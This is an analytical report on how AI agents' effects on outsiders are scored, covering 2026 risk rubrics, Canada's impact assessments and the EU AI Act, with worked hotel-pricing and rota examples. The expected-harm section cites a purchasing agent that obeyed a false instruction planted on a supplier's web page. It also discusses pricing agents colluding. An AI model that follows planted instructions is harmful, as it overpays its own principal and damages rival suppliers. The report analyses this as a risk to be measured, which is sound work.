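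2. Competition for the comparers prevents it from earning more than that on average.
3. The average margin per guest is therefore 100 × (1 − σ), where σ is the share of guests who compare.

If 20 per cent of guests compare prices, they pay 116 on average and the others pay 121. If personal agents raise the share to 60 per cent, the averages fall to 76 and 86. Guests with no agent then save 35 without doing anything, an effect Armstrong calls a search externality.

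Agents that cancel forgotten subscriptions can raise prices for other subscribers. Imagine a service with 100 subscribers, 20 of whom have forgotten about it. Each active user costs 8 a month to serve, and competition keeps revenue equal to cost. Serving the 80 active users costs 640 a month, so each of the 100 subscribers pays 6.40. If agents cancel all 20 forgotten subscriptions, the remaining 80 people each pay 8. If agents cancel only ten, the price rises to 7.11, and the ten forgetful people without agents pay more for something they don't use. Armstrong calls this arrangement, in which some customers' mistakes fund a better deal for others, a ripoff externality.

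Ending such a subsidy may well be fair. When agents cancel all 20 subscriptions, the forgetful customers save a total of 128 a month and the active ones pay 128 more, so the change is purely a transfer. A deployer that counted only its own users' savings would not notice that the active customers were paying more.

When agents find coupons for their users, the effect on customers without agents depends on how the shop responds. For example, a shop that charges 100 and offers a coupon for 20 off, which 30 per cent of customers use, receives 94 on average. If agents raise that share to 80 per cent, the shop can still receive 94 by raising its list price to 110, in which case customers without agents pay 10 more than before. It can also abolish the coupon and charge everyone 94, in which case they pay 6 less than before. Armstrong warns that "small changes in model assumptions" can turn one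 kind of externality into the other.

The direction of an effect can also change over time. Cowen expects sellers' agents to collude in some markets, possibly without the merchants intending it, but notes that collusion tends to be unstable. Prices might climb for a while and then suddenly drop, so a short trial of the hotel agent could find either rising or falling prices, depending on when it ran.

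If an effect's gains and losses might cancel out, an assessor should record it as uncertain and note what evidence would resolve the uncertainty. Entering zero would make it look the same as an effect that had been measured and found negligible.

### A record for each task

A deployer could keep a record with nine fields for each task, or for each version of a task that needs its own label. Any later score would be based on this record.

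| Field | Example entry for hotel pricing |
|---|---|
| Task and goal | Sets nightly prices to maximise each hotel's own profit |
| Tools and data | Can change listed prices; reads rivals' public prices but not their bookings |
| Deployment | Independent hotels in seaside towns; a clerk approves increases above 20 per cent |
| Market and adoption share | Rooms in the same town: 10 per cent now, 30 per cent expected in a year; share of similar products unknown |
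| Outsiders affected | Guests, and hotels that do not use the agent |
| What they could lose or gain | Guests could pay more than the competitive price; other hotels could charge more |
| How it happens | Joint effect of many agents |
| Direction | Uncertain: depends on whether agents match each other's price cuts and how many guests compare hotels |
| Evidence | Studies of rents and petrol; no test of this agent |

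The field for outsiders exists because the people who can reduce a risk are often not the ones who bear it. In an MIT survey described in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, experts held developers, regulators and standards bodies mainly responsible for reducing AI risks but expected the general public to suffer most of the consequences.

The developer can fill in the goal, tools and data from the design, but will need its customers' help to describe the deployment. The adoption share is the easiest entry to get wrong. If the developer's agent prices 10 per cent of a town's rooms and a competitor's similar agent prices another 50 per cent, the share that affects guests is the combined 60 per cent.

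## Scoring agent tasks with risk rubrics

A risk rubric is a scoring sheet that turns features of a task into a risk tier. The hypothetical firm could use one to assign each task a tier from its record, which managers could then act on. Several groups published rubrics for AI agents in 2026, mostly to rate how much damage an agent could do if something went wrong. These rubrics tend to rank deletion first among the firm's three tasks, as OpenAI's criteria do.

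### How ARC assigns a tier

One of the most detailed is the Agent Risk Classification framework, or ARC, which Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) set out in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. All three work at the Responsible AI Institute, which also uses the rubric in an initiative for financial firms. (A different scheme from Singapore, which Khoo, Foo and Lee introduce in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, has the same abbreviation.)

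An assessment under ARC has four steps that affect the result:

1. The assessor chooses an autonomy level from 1, where the user directs every action, to 5, where the user can only watch.
2. The assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, leaving out any that don't apply.
3. The software averages the scores and notes the highest one.
4. It then assigns a tier. A single 3, or autonomy level 5, puts the agent in Tier 3, high risk. Otherwise, a highest score of 2 or an average of at least 1.5 puts it in Tier 2. Only an agent that scores 1 on every dimension can be in Tier 1.

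Under the rule as written, the average score never separates low from medium risk, though Liu and colleagues include it for that purpose. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Tier 1. The highest score alone determines the tier unless the autonomy level raises it.

Liu and colleagues deliberately let a single high score decide the tier, arguing that no number of low-risk features should offset a high-risk one. For example, a decision support system, such as software that advises doctors, averages only 1.42, but it may handle regulated health data, which scores a 3 and puts it in the top tier. The argument is sound for immediate harm, since a lack of long-term memory doesn't make an agent that can wipe a database any safer.

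Each tier comes with suggested controls. Tier 1 calls for basics such as documentation and audit logs, and Tier 2 for measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can require outside validation, reports to regulators and board approval.

### The three tasks under ARC

The scores below apply ARC's criteria to the hypothetical firm. Where the criteria are ambiguous, they follow the scores Liu and colleagues gave to similar agents. They are based on the assumption that a person approves each deletion, a manager reads each rota, and the pricing agent works inside the hotel's own systems and receives rivals' public prices in a daily file.

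| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Deletion | Pricing | Rotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority | Power to execute full transactions | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| System reach | Access to third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 | 2 | 1 |
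| Blast radius | Organisation-wide or public-facing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Control authority | Command of many other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combining information across sessions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress | Several outside routes for data to leave | 1 | 1 | 1 |
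| **Total** | | **18** | **18** | **15** |
| **Tier** | | **3** | **2** | **2** |

Deletion and pricing have the same total, but deletion is in the top tier because its effects are irreversible. Ranked by total within Tier 2, the tasks are deletion, pricing and rotas, which is also their order for immediate harm.

A defender of ARC could reply that an assessor should read "public-facing" more broadly, which the wording allows. Hotel prices are on public display, so pricing would then score 3 for blast radius and join deletion in Tier 3. An assessor could also call the agent a continuous feedback loop, because tonight's prices affect the bookings it uses to set tomorrow's.

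But a broad reading gives pricing a high label for reasons unrelated to what guests pay. It would also assign the top tier to an agent that tells guests when breakfast starts, because that agent faces the public too. Liu and colleagues read the criterion more narrowly, giving a blast radius score of 1 to knowledge assistants, a group that includes customer-facing agents that answer common questions.

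System reach has the same problem. If one hotel connected its pricing agent to an outside booking website, the agent would move to Tier 3 even if no other hotel in town used it. Five neighbouring hotels that kept their agents inside their own systems would all stay in Tier 2, although together they might be able to raise prices across the town.

ARC gives a system made up of several agents the tier of its riskiest member. This works when one dangerous agent can misdirect the others, but it doesn't account for effects the agents produce together. Eight medium-risk pricing agents, for example, would still count as medium risk. Liu and colleagues plan to extend the framework to multi-agent systems.

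### Whether a crowded top tier still sorts

Liu and colleagues illustrate ARC with a typical example of each of seven agent types.

| Agent type | Total | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 28 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Physical agent, such as a robot | 23 | 1.92 | 3 |
| Decision support system | 17 | 1.42 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 15 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 14 | 1.17 | 2 |
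| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 1.17 | 2 |

Four of the seven are in the top tier and none is in Tier 1, the lowest. Only 11 of the 84 individual scores are 3s, but under ARC's rule they are enough to put those four in the top tier. Tier 1 is very hard to reach. Even the autocomplete tool, whose suggestions do nothing until a developer accepts them, misses it because the tool remembers the current session and can see confidential code.

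Tier 3 should perhaps include even more agent types. Under ARC, the power to execute full transactions scores 3 for action authority. Transaction agents make purchases and payments, yet Liu and colleagues score them 1 for action authority, as well as for blast radius and reversibility. Correcting the action authority score alone would put five of the seven types in Tier 3.

A tier that holds most tasks can still be useful if the harmful ones are concentrated in it. Suppose the firm's 40 tasks split in the same proportions as the seven types, with 23 in Tier 3 and 17 in Tier 2, and five of the 40 will seriously harm outsiders. If the tiers were unrelated to such harm, about three of the five would land in Tier 3. Finding all five there would be encouraging but not conclusive, since it would happen by chance about one time in twenty. The firm would also have 18 false alarms to investigate.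 Based on the scores above, rotas and pricing would be among the 17 tasks it set aside.

Liu and colleagues discuss the objection that their rule is too restrictive. They note that Britain's National Health Service introduced ambient voice technology despite its high-risk features, and they credit the technology with large gains in efficiency. They answer that early warnings encourage developers to build in safeguards. That is a reasonable defence of strictness, but it does not help a firm decide which of its 23 high-risk tasks to examine first.

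Averaging risk scores puts fewer agents in the top tier. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes scoring an agent from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how fast its policy changes, then taking a weighted average. An average of 2.5 or more, which is 10 out of 12 points if the weights are equal, would trigger mandatory controls. In the paper's examples, a trading agent that keeps updating its policy scores 10 or 11 points, while a conventional trading rules engine scores 6 or 7.

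However, averaging hides dangers concentrated in one dimension, which ARC is meant to catch. With equal weights, an agent whose mistakes are irreversible would trigger the controls only if it also scored at least seven of the nine points available on the other three dimensions. The firm's deletion agent would still rank above its pricing agent, but they would score about 1.75 and 1.25, so neither would trigger the controls.

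### Irreversibility weights and action classes

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way to price insurance against agents' mistakes. They score each action in a run separately, and irreversibility multiplies everything else:

action risk = irreversibility × (weighted sum of blast radius, uncertainty, timing and attribution)

Reading a file has an irreversibility weight of 0, so it adds no risk, no matter what its other scores are. The weight is 0.10 for editing a file that keeps its earlier versions, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for completing a financial transaction and 1.00 for permanently deleting something.

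In one worked example, an agent takes ten actions to fix a date error in a company's database. Eight only read or test things and score zero. Editing the code that reads dates scores 0.08, and changing the live database without a trial run scores 0.62. The formula for the whole run gives extra weight to the riskiest actions, so the database change accounts for most of the estimated 22 per cent chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. An insurer could require a person to check only that step.

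For the hypothetical firm, permanent deletion would have a weight of 1.00. Changing a listed price most resembles a request that has the same effect however often the agent repeats it, and such requests have a weight of 0.25. A draft rota saved alongside its earlier versions would have a weight of 0.10. The tasks again rank in the order deletion, pricing, rotas.

The method also understates harm to outsiders in two other ways. First, it measures the loss that the insured customer could claim, and a hotel that earns more by overcharging guests has none. Second, it discounts harm with several causes, because an insurer finds it hard to show which agent was responsible. If five hotels' agents jointly keep prices high, the score for each falls.

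The score is only moderately informative, even for ordinary failures. Given one failed and one successful run from a set of 5,000 coding runs, it would rank the failed run as riskier about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. A model trained on the sequences of tool calls reached 68 per cent. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can see how it is calculated.

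Financial firms could instead classify agents by what they are allowed to do. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, define twelve classes of action, numbered A1 to A12 and ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo:

- **A1 to A4:** reading, analysing, drafting for a person, and recommending.
- **A5 and A6:** writing to internal records, and committing internal changes such as closing a case.
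- **A7 to A10:** communicating with outsiders, making limited transactions, moving funds, and filing reports with regulators.
- **A11 and A12:** changing permissions or infrastructure, and creating or empowering other agents.

The classes are for finance, but they fit the firm's tasks fairly well. Deleting a database is closest to A11, publishing a room price to A7 and drafting a rota to A3, which gives the same order as before.

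Hsu and colleagues' scheme records more about who is affected than the other schemes do. Each agent's profile must also describe the agent's effect on customers and the market, as well as the range of parties it could affect. These entries appear beside the autonomy tier and do not change the action class. The pricing agent's profile could therefore list every guest in town as an affected party, and its action class would still be A7.

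Hsu and colleagues also note that any scheme that profiles agents one at a time can miss faults the agents share. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a single internal platform. If one of the platform's shared tools were compromised, the fault could affect every agent that used it without appearing in any of their individual profiles. They therefore propose a separate profile for the platform, stating the most that any agent built on it can do.

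In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use four tiers, from low to critical, based on the likely consequences of failure. They introduce the scheme by remarking that a scheduling assistant should not need the same safeguards as a clinical agent. They rate healthcare as critical, and scheduling and content generation as moderate.

That makes sense for an assistant that arranges meetings, which is probably what they had in mind. A shop's rota agent also does scheduling, but in Schneider and Harknett's survey of shop and restaurant workers, those with cancelled shifts were much more likely to be distressed. Syed and colleagues place human resources systems in the high tier, so an assessor could justify either label for the rota agent, and the choice would depend on which department bought the software rather than how much notice staff receive.

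### The expected-harm formula

A rubric could replace ordinal scores with an estimate of expected harm. In symbols, the formula that Darapaneni and colleagues propose is:

expected harm = sum over affected parties of (P × E × A × S)

- *P* is the probability that the agent fails.
- *E* is the value at risk for that party.
- *A* is the agent's authority, meaning how much it can change without a person.
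- *S* is the number of further steps that the error spreads through before someone catches it.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent, which obeyed a false instruction on a supplier's web page, may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. At 20 per cent above the market price, a 50,000-rupee order wastes about 8,300 rupees, and forty such orders before the monthly review waste about 333,000. If the chance of such a failure is 5 per cent a month, the manufacturer's expected loss is about 16,700 rupees a month. If the rival supplier would have made 4,000 rupees of profit on each order, the externality is the rival's expected loss of 8,000 rupees a month.

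The formula helps the deployer see which risks it can reduce without a better model. Reviewing orders every week would cut the spread from forty orders to about ten, and both losses by three-quarters. Limiting each order to 10,000 rupees would cut both losses by four-fifths, provided the agent did not place more orders. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the formula counts only costs, and that a full account would subtract benefits to outsiders, such as the favoured supplier's extra profit.

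The formula gives zero for agents that never fail, so it can leave out the larger harm. Suppose five hotels with 50 rooms each use the pricing agent, and on one night in a thousand it lists a hotel's rooms at 15 instead of 150. The hotel loses up to 6,750 that night, so the expected loss across the five is up to about 34 a night. The guests who book those rooms gain from the error. Now suppose the agents make no mistakes but keep prices at 120 when independent competition would have produced 90. If the hotels fill 200 rooms, guests overpay by 6,000 every night, and the formula still gives zero.

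Several other 2026 schemes have the same limitation. *Recursive Governance* (2026), for example, scores an agent's impact by the most damage that an incorrect or attacker-induced output could cause, so it does not count a correct output that harms someone else.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, use a broader definition in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and blast radius. A harmful action need not be a mistake, so an assessor could count high prices as harmful. Severity falls only to the extent that someone can detect and repair the damage. Guests who don't know what a competitive price would have been cannot detect the overcharge, so it would keep its full severity.

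But replacing "failure" with "harmful action" doesn't solve the problem, because an assessor would then have to know that 120 is above the competitive price, which depends on what the other hotels use. Adding up separate scores doesn't help either. In the two-station German petrol markets, margins rose only once both stations used the software, so assessing each station's adoption separately would have produced two scores of zero and a total of zero.

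Expected harm also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. On average, one fails per day, whether they run on separate models or share one. If they run on separate models that fail independently, the chance that ten fail on the same day is tiny. If they share a model and every failure comes from a fault in it, all 100 fail at once on one day in a hundred. Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more agents cannot reduce this kind of risk.

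### Fields for an externality rubric

A rubric for effects on outsiders would need different fields. The four below are inferred from the documented cases of past automation and the gaps in the 2026 rubrics, and nobody has tested them. Each is scored 0 for no, 1 for partly or 2 for yes. This rubric is far cruder than the long questionnaire Canada's government uses for its own automated decisions, but an assessor could fill it in from each task's record.

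| Field | Deletion | Pricing, 10% of rooms | Pricing, 60% of rooms | Rotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent meet its goal by moving costs onto outsiders? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Is it hard for outsiders to refuse or go elsewhere? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Do similar agents react to each other or tend to make the same choices? | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Do similar agents cover much of a local market, or use up most of a resource's spare capacity? | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
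| **Cost-shifting score** (lower of the first two) | **0** | **0** | **1** | **2** |
| **Joint-effect score** (lower of the last two) | **0** | **0** | **2** | **0** |

The rubric uses the lower score in each pair because the harm usually needs both conditions. An agent that tries to charge more does little damage if guests can easily book elsewhere, and agents that react to each other matter little if they price only a tenth of the town's rooms. The higher of the two results is the task's external score. Rotas score 2 regardless of how many hotels use the agent, while the score for pricing rises from 0 to 2 as more hotels sign up.

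The third field covers both agents that behave alike and agents that respond to each other. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to agents, notes that agents' actions are often more correlated than the human actions they replace, because the agents have similar training. It describes the resulting large-scale risks as still mostly theoretical, which is a reason not to let this field raise the score by itself.

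The fourth field needs a threshold, which will differ between hotels, roads and volunteer maintainers. It is also the hardest field to fill in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that where agents from many organisations interact, nobody can verify how many of them rely on the same model. An assessor who doesn't know the share should write "unknown" instead of 0.

The rubric ranks the firm's tasks sensibly, but this is weak evidence that it works, because its fields came from those same tasks. A fair test would use tasks that played no part in the rubric's design. The rubric would also miss some harm. A single hotel with a much better algorithm than its rivals might raise prices even at a low adoption share, yet its agent would score 0 under the lower-score rule.

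Adding these fields to ARC as new dimensions would give an agent more chances to score a 3, which would crowd the top tier further. The combined label also wouldn't show which precautions a task needs. Deletion and widely adopted pricing could both end up in Tier 3, but the backups and human approval that deletion needs wouldn't lower a guest's bill. With two separate labels, the firm could see that deletion is high for immediate harm and low for external harm, and choose its precautions accordingly.

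## Impact assessments and legal risk classes

An impact assessment is a structured review of who a system will affect and how, completed before the system is used. Canada's government has required its departments to complete one for automated decisions since April 2019. The European Union instead sorts AI systems into legal classes by what their makers intend them to do. Both approaches can cover harm from a system that works as intended, which most of the 2026 rubrics leave out. Neither requires a company to find out how many other organisations use similar software.

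### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final result. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
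|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including its reasons and the people it serves | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The impact questions cover rights, equality, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. They count for slightly less than the questions about data, so the scoring gives more weight to risks that a privacy office would recognise. A system that received every impact point and none elsewhere would score 31 per cent, though no real system would score so unevenly.

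The percentage score determines the level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) 26 to 50, Level III (high) 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) 76 and above. Higher levels bring stricter requirements. Under the government's directive, a system can make Level I and II decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

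Mitigation can lower the score. The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80 per cent of them, which takes 62 points, has 15 per cent deducted from its risk score. Suppose a system has a raw score of 90:

- Without the deduction, 90 ÷ 169 = 53 per cent, which is Level III.
- With it, 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45 per cent, which is Level II.

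The deduction has the same effect on any raw score from 86 to 99. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, while departments with 62 and 77 points get the same one.

Rewarding precautions encourages departments to build them in early. But many of the mitigation questions concern records and procedures, which help people discover or challenge a bad decision without making the decision any less important to them. In the example, good record-keeping could help remove the requirement that a human make the decision.

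The Secretariat also states that carrying out the measures required for a level does not change the level. This is compatible with the deduction, which credits a department only for measures it reports in the questionnaire. If the department adds more afterwards, it has to complete a new assessment before they count.

### What happens when nobody knows the answer

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must "select the lowest score option for the question." This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has. But it can understate risk, because an unknown answer to a risk question gets the same score as the lowest-risk answer.

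Suppose 10 of the points in the system's raw score of 90 come from effects on people's health and income that the department would discover only by studying them. Without the study, the score would be 80, or 47 per cent, which would put the system at Level II before any deduction for mitigation. Doing the study raises the system to Level III, where the department faces stricter rules.

Social effects are especially likely to disappear this way. A department knows from the first day whether its system uses personal information, but it may not know whether a decision will make people lose sleep or push them into debt. The published score then doesn't show whether the department found a small effect or never measured it.

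When some answers are unknown, it would be better to report a range of scores. The system above would score between 80 and 90, and the department could report it as "Level II or III, depending on effects on health and income". The department would then know which question to investigate first. Choosing the highest score for every unknown would not work as well at the start of a project, when a team knows so little that most systems would score near the top.

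As a partial safeguard, Canada requires departments to repeat the assessment before launch and review it on a schedule afterwards because, as the Secretariat acknowledges, it is difficult to anticipate every risk during development. The repeat assessment helps with questions that departments can answer by examining the finished system, but less with effects that appear only after the system has been in use for months.

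### A published assessment of unemployment claims

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts old claims for unemployment benefits. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. The department had received about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the claims with no predicted change so that officers could concentrate on the others.

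The tool gave the system 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points and placed it at Level I. That level required no peer review, no notice to claimants and no direct human involvement in decisions. The department had to publish a general explanation of how the system worked.

Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system used personal information (4 points) or connected to other IT systems (4 points). The five questions about effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment contributed one point each, because the department answered "Little to no impact" to all five.

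The department gave thin reasons for its ratings. It explained the low ratings for rights and equality with a paragraph about reducing officers' backlog, which it also pasted into four other answers. It said there would be little impact on health because officers could focus on more important work, and it gave the same reason, word for word, for little impact on the environment. Neither passage describes what happens to a claimant.

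The answer on economic interests is more informative. The department put the model's accuracy for unchanged claims at 90 per cent, and described the worst case as wrongly closing the claim of someone who is owed more. The 90 per cent could mean that nine in ten of the claims the model labels "no change" really are unchanged. Closing 100,000 claims with that label would then wrongly close 10,000, including some from people who were underpaid. It could also mean that the model finds nine in ten of the claims that really are unchanged, in which case the figure can't be used to estimate how many underpaid people the model would miss.

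The department planned random checks by staff, and an officer would still recalculate a claim if the claimant asked. Recalculation on request protects people who suspect an error, but those who don't know a recalculation was due are unlikely to ask for one. The department consulted its lawyers, policy staff and privacy office, but nobody outside the federal government.

More careful answers might not have changed the level. The department's score of 30 points is 18 per cent of the current maximum, though the department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. One more point on each of the five impact questions would bring the total to 35, or 21 per cent, which is still Level I.

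### What Canada's assessments have achieved

Federal departments had published 22 of these assessments by August 2024, according to Kaye's World Privacy Forum article *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the process at the Treasury Board, told Kaye that their quality varied but had improved. IT departments had often completed the early ones alone, and Deshaies and a colleague found that assessments got better when lawyers and subject specialists took part.

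Publishing impact assessments has helped people outside government. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, had repeatedly failed to obtain the government's analyses of how its triage tools affected different groups. When the immigration department published one of these analyses with its assessment of a work-permit tool, lawyers learned that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants, and they could use that knowledge on behalf of their clients.

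Kaye gives no example of a department that delayed, redesigned or dropped a system because of its score. Such cases may exist but be missing from the public record, since a team that abandons a project early has no final assessment to publish. Still, the record is better evidence that assessments increase transparency than that they prevent harm.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) find that most methods for evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they are usable or effective. They count a method as effective only if using it causes the intended result. In their own method, outside assessors interview a range of people, from managers to affected communities. They have done early tests of it on two systems and in six expert interviews, but say that only longer and larger studies could establish its impact.

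The Treasury Board publishes its questionnaire under an open licence, so the hypothetical firm could adapt it, but the scoring would cause problems. The rota agent uses staff members' personal information to make decisions about them, and this kind of use added 6 points to the score in the unemployment assessment. Because the hotel-pricing agent uses no personal information, rotas would rank above pricing partly on privacy grounds, regardless of whether staff got two days' notice of their shifts or two weeks'.

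The other problem is that none of the tool's risk areas covers how many other organisations use the same system. A government can reasonably leave this out, because Canada has only one federal unemployment insurance programme, and a system that the programme adopts may reach every claimant at once. A company that sells to competing hotels would have to add its own question about how many of them use the system.

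### How the EU AI Act assigns a class

The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and treats some other uses as high-risk. Systems at the lower levels face lighter requirements or none.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers only specific uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

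The Act's definition of "deployer" is narrower than the one given earlier. It means the organisation that uses a system, such as a hotel or shop chain. The firm that develops the agent and puts it on the market is the "provider", and the provider must work out the agent's risk class before release.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on the provider's intended purpose. Having a person approve each decision does not remove the system from the list. Under several rubrics, by contrast, a shop rota gets a lower score because a manager approves it.

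The intended purpose includes uses the provider describes in its sales materials as well as its technical documents. If the hypothetical firm advertised a general-purpose agent that could do almost any office job, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the firm's advertisements showed the agent ranking job applicants.

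A customer can also change an agent's risk class by repurposing it. If the firm sold an agent that planned rotas using only staff availability, and a shop chain then used it to rank staff by punctuality, the chain could take on the provider's legal duties.

The class is the same throughout the EU and does not depend on how many customers the system has, so a system used by one hotel would get the same class as one used by every hotel in a town. Of the four possible units for a label, the Act uses the *task*, with some allowance for the setting in which the provider intends the system to run.

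Before adding a use to Annex III, the Commission must consider, among other factors in Article 7, how widely organisations use such systems or are likely to. The rapid spread of a kind of agent could therefore lead to a new entry, but only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers do not have to assess how widely their individual products will be adopted.

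### Rents, petrol and rotas under Annex III

Three of the documented cases from past automation show how well this list would catch effects on outsiders.

| Task | Closest entry in Annex III | Likely class under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending rents for flats | Credit scoring | Not high-risk |
| Setting petrol prices | None | Not high-risk |
| Drafting rotas from sales forecasts and staff availability | Decisions affecting terms of work | Unclear |
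| Drafting rotas by ranking staff on punctuality or ratings | Allocating tasks by behaviour | High-risk |

Software that sets rents is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, though a closely related use is. The Act describes housing as an essential private service, and software that scores people's creditworthiness to decide whether they can rent a home is high-risk. But the European Commission explains that a pricing system does not fall under the credit-scoring entry, even if it uses someone's credit score. The only prices Annex III mentions are those of life and health insurance. A tool that raised rents for every tenant in a building would therefore not be high-risk, even though a tool for rejecting a single applicant could be.

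Petrol pricing is further from being high-risk. The entry for critical infrastructure includes road traffic and the supply of gas, water, heating and electricity, but it concerns safety components, whose failure could endanger people. A program that sets pump prices is not a safety component. The guidelines mention prices for ordinary customers mainly in a footnote about taxi apps, where an algorithm that sets drivers' pay is high-risk but one that sets only passengers' fares need not be.

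The Act leaves out prices largely by design. It protects health, safety and fundamental rights, while competition law and newer statutes on pricing algorithms deal with overcharging. A company could mistake "not high-risk" for "harmless to outsiders", but the risk class doesn't indicate whether drivers will pay more.

The risk class of rota software can depend on a detail of its design. The guidelines give a high-risk example in which a retailer's software ranks staff by punctuality, missed shifts, customer ratings and how often they decline a shift. The software gives the most important shifts to the highest-ranked staff, and those lower down may get fewer shifts and less predictable hours.

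Gap's scheduling software assigned shifts by staff availability. The Commission says that assigning work by availability does not count as relying on someone's behaviour or personal traits. Such a rota is high-risk only if it affects the *terms* of work, which include working time and rest. A "significant change to regular working hours" would count, but everyday decisions, such as when to take lunch during a shift, would not.

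It is hard to say where a weekly rota falls between these two. The wording also makes it difficult for people with the worst schedules to show a change in regular hours, because they may not have any. For a part-timer at Gap, for example, weeks of 5 and 31 hours could both be ordinary.

The law firm Faegre Drinker reads the draft as presuming that shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk. That is a prudent assumption for an employer, but the Commission's own wording on availability is narrower. A software company that wanted the lower risk class might remove punctuality scores from its product but still let employers assign shifts at short notice. Staff would benefit from no longer losing shifts for declining an offer, but their hours could be just as unpredictable.

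### The exemptions in Article 6

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk class if it has little influence on the decision. Article 6 allows this in four situations, and the provider judges for itself whether one applies. For the rota agent, they would work roughly as follows:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples include software that finds a convenient time for a job interview. A full rota goes well beyond that, because it settles how many hours people work and how much they earn.
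- It improves work that a person has already finished. An agent could check a manager's completed rota and flag two shifts that are too close together. It could not replace the rota with a substantially different one.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions. An agent could show that a shop often changes its Saturday shifts at the last minute, provided that it didn't evaluate individual managers or staff.
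- It does preparatory work, such as looking up the rules on rest periods. Recommending who should work on Friday would not qualify, since that shapes the decision itself.

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as performance or reliability. The agent that ranks staff by punctuality would therefore remain high-risk even if it only made suggestions.

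The Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly and has anticipated that firms might split a system into parts to qualify for them. Suppose the firm split its rota product into one agent that rated staff, one that forecast sales and one that matched people to shifts. Each might look minor, but the law treats them as a single system if their combined output influences who works when.

The draft guidelines' main provision for joint effects covers only agents that form part of the same system. Pricing agents at eight competing hotels are eight separate systems, and nothing in the draft combines them, even if each agent reacts to the other seven.

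### The fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out an assessment of their own before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not cover the critical-infrastructure entries. The assessment must describe:

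1. the process in which the organisation will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific harms they may suffer;
5. the arrangements for human oversight;
6. what the organisation will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

The organisation then notifies the authority that supervises AI products in its country. It does not have to wait for approval. It can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, but must update the information when something changes.

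A clothing chain would normally be exempt from the assessment, even if its scheduling agent were high-risk, because selling clothes is not a public service. A public hospital that used the same agent to schedule nurses would have to do the assessment and write down who might be harmed, even if the nurses' schedules were identical to those of the chain's workers.

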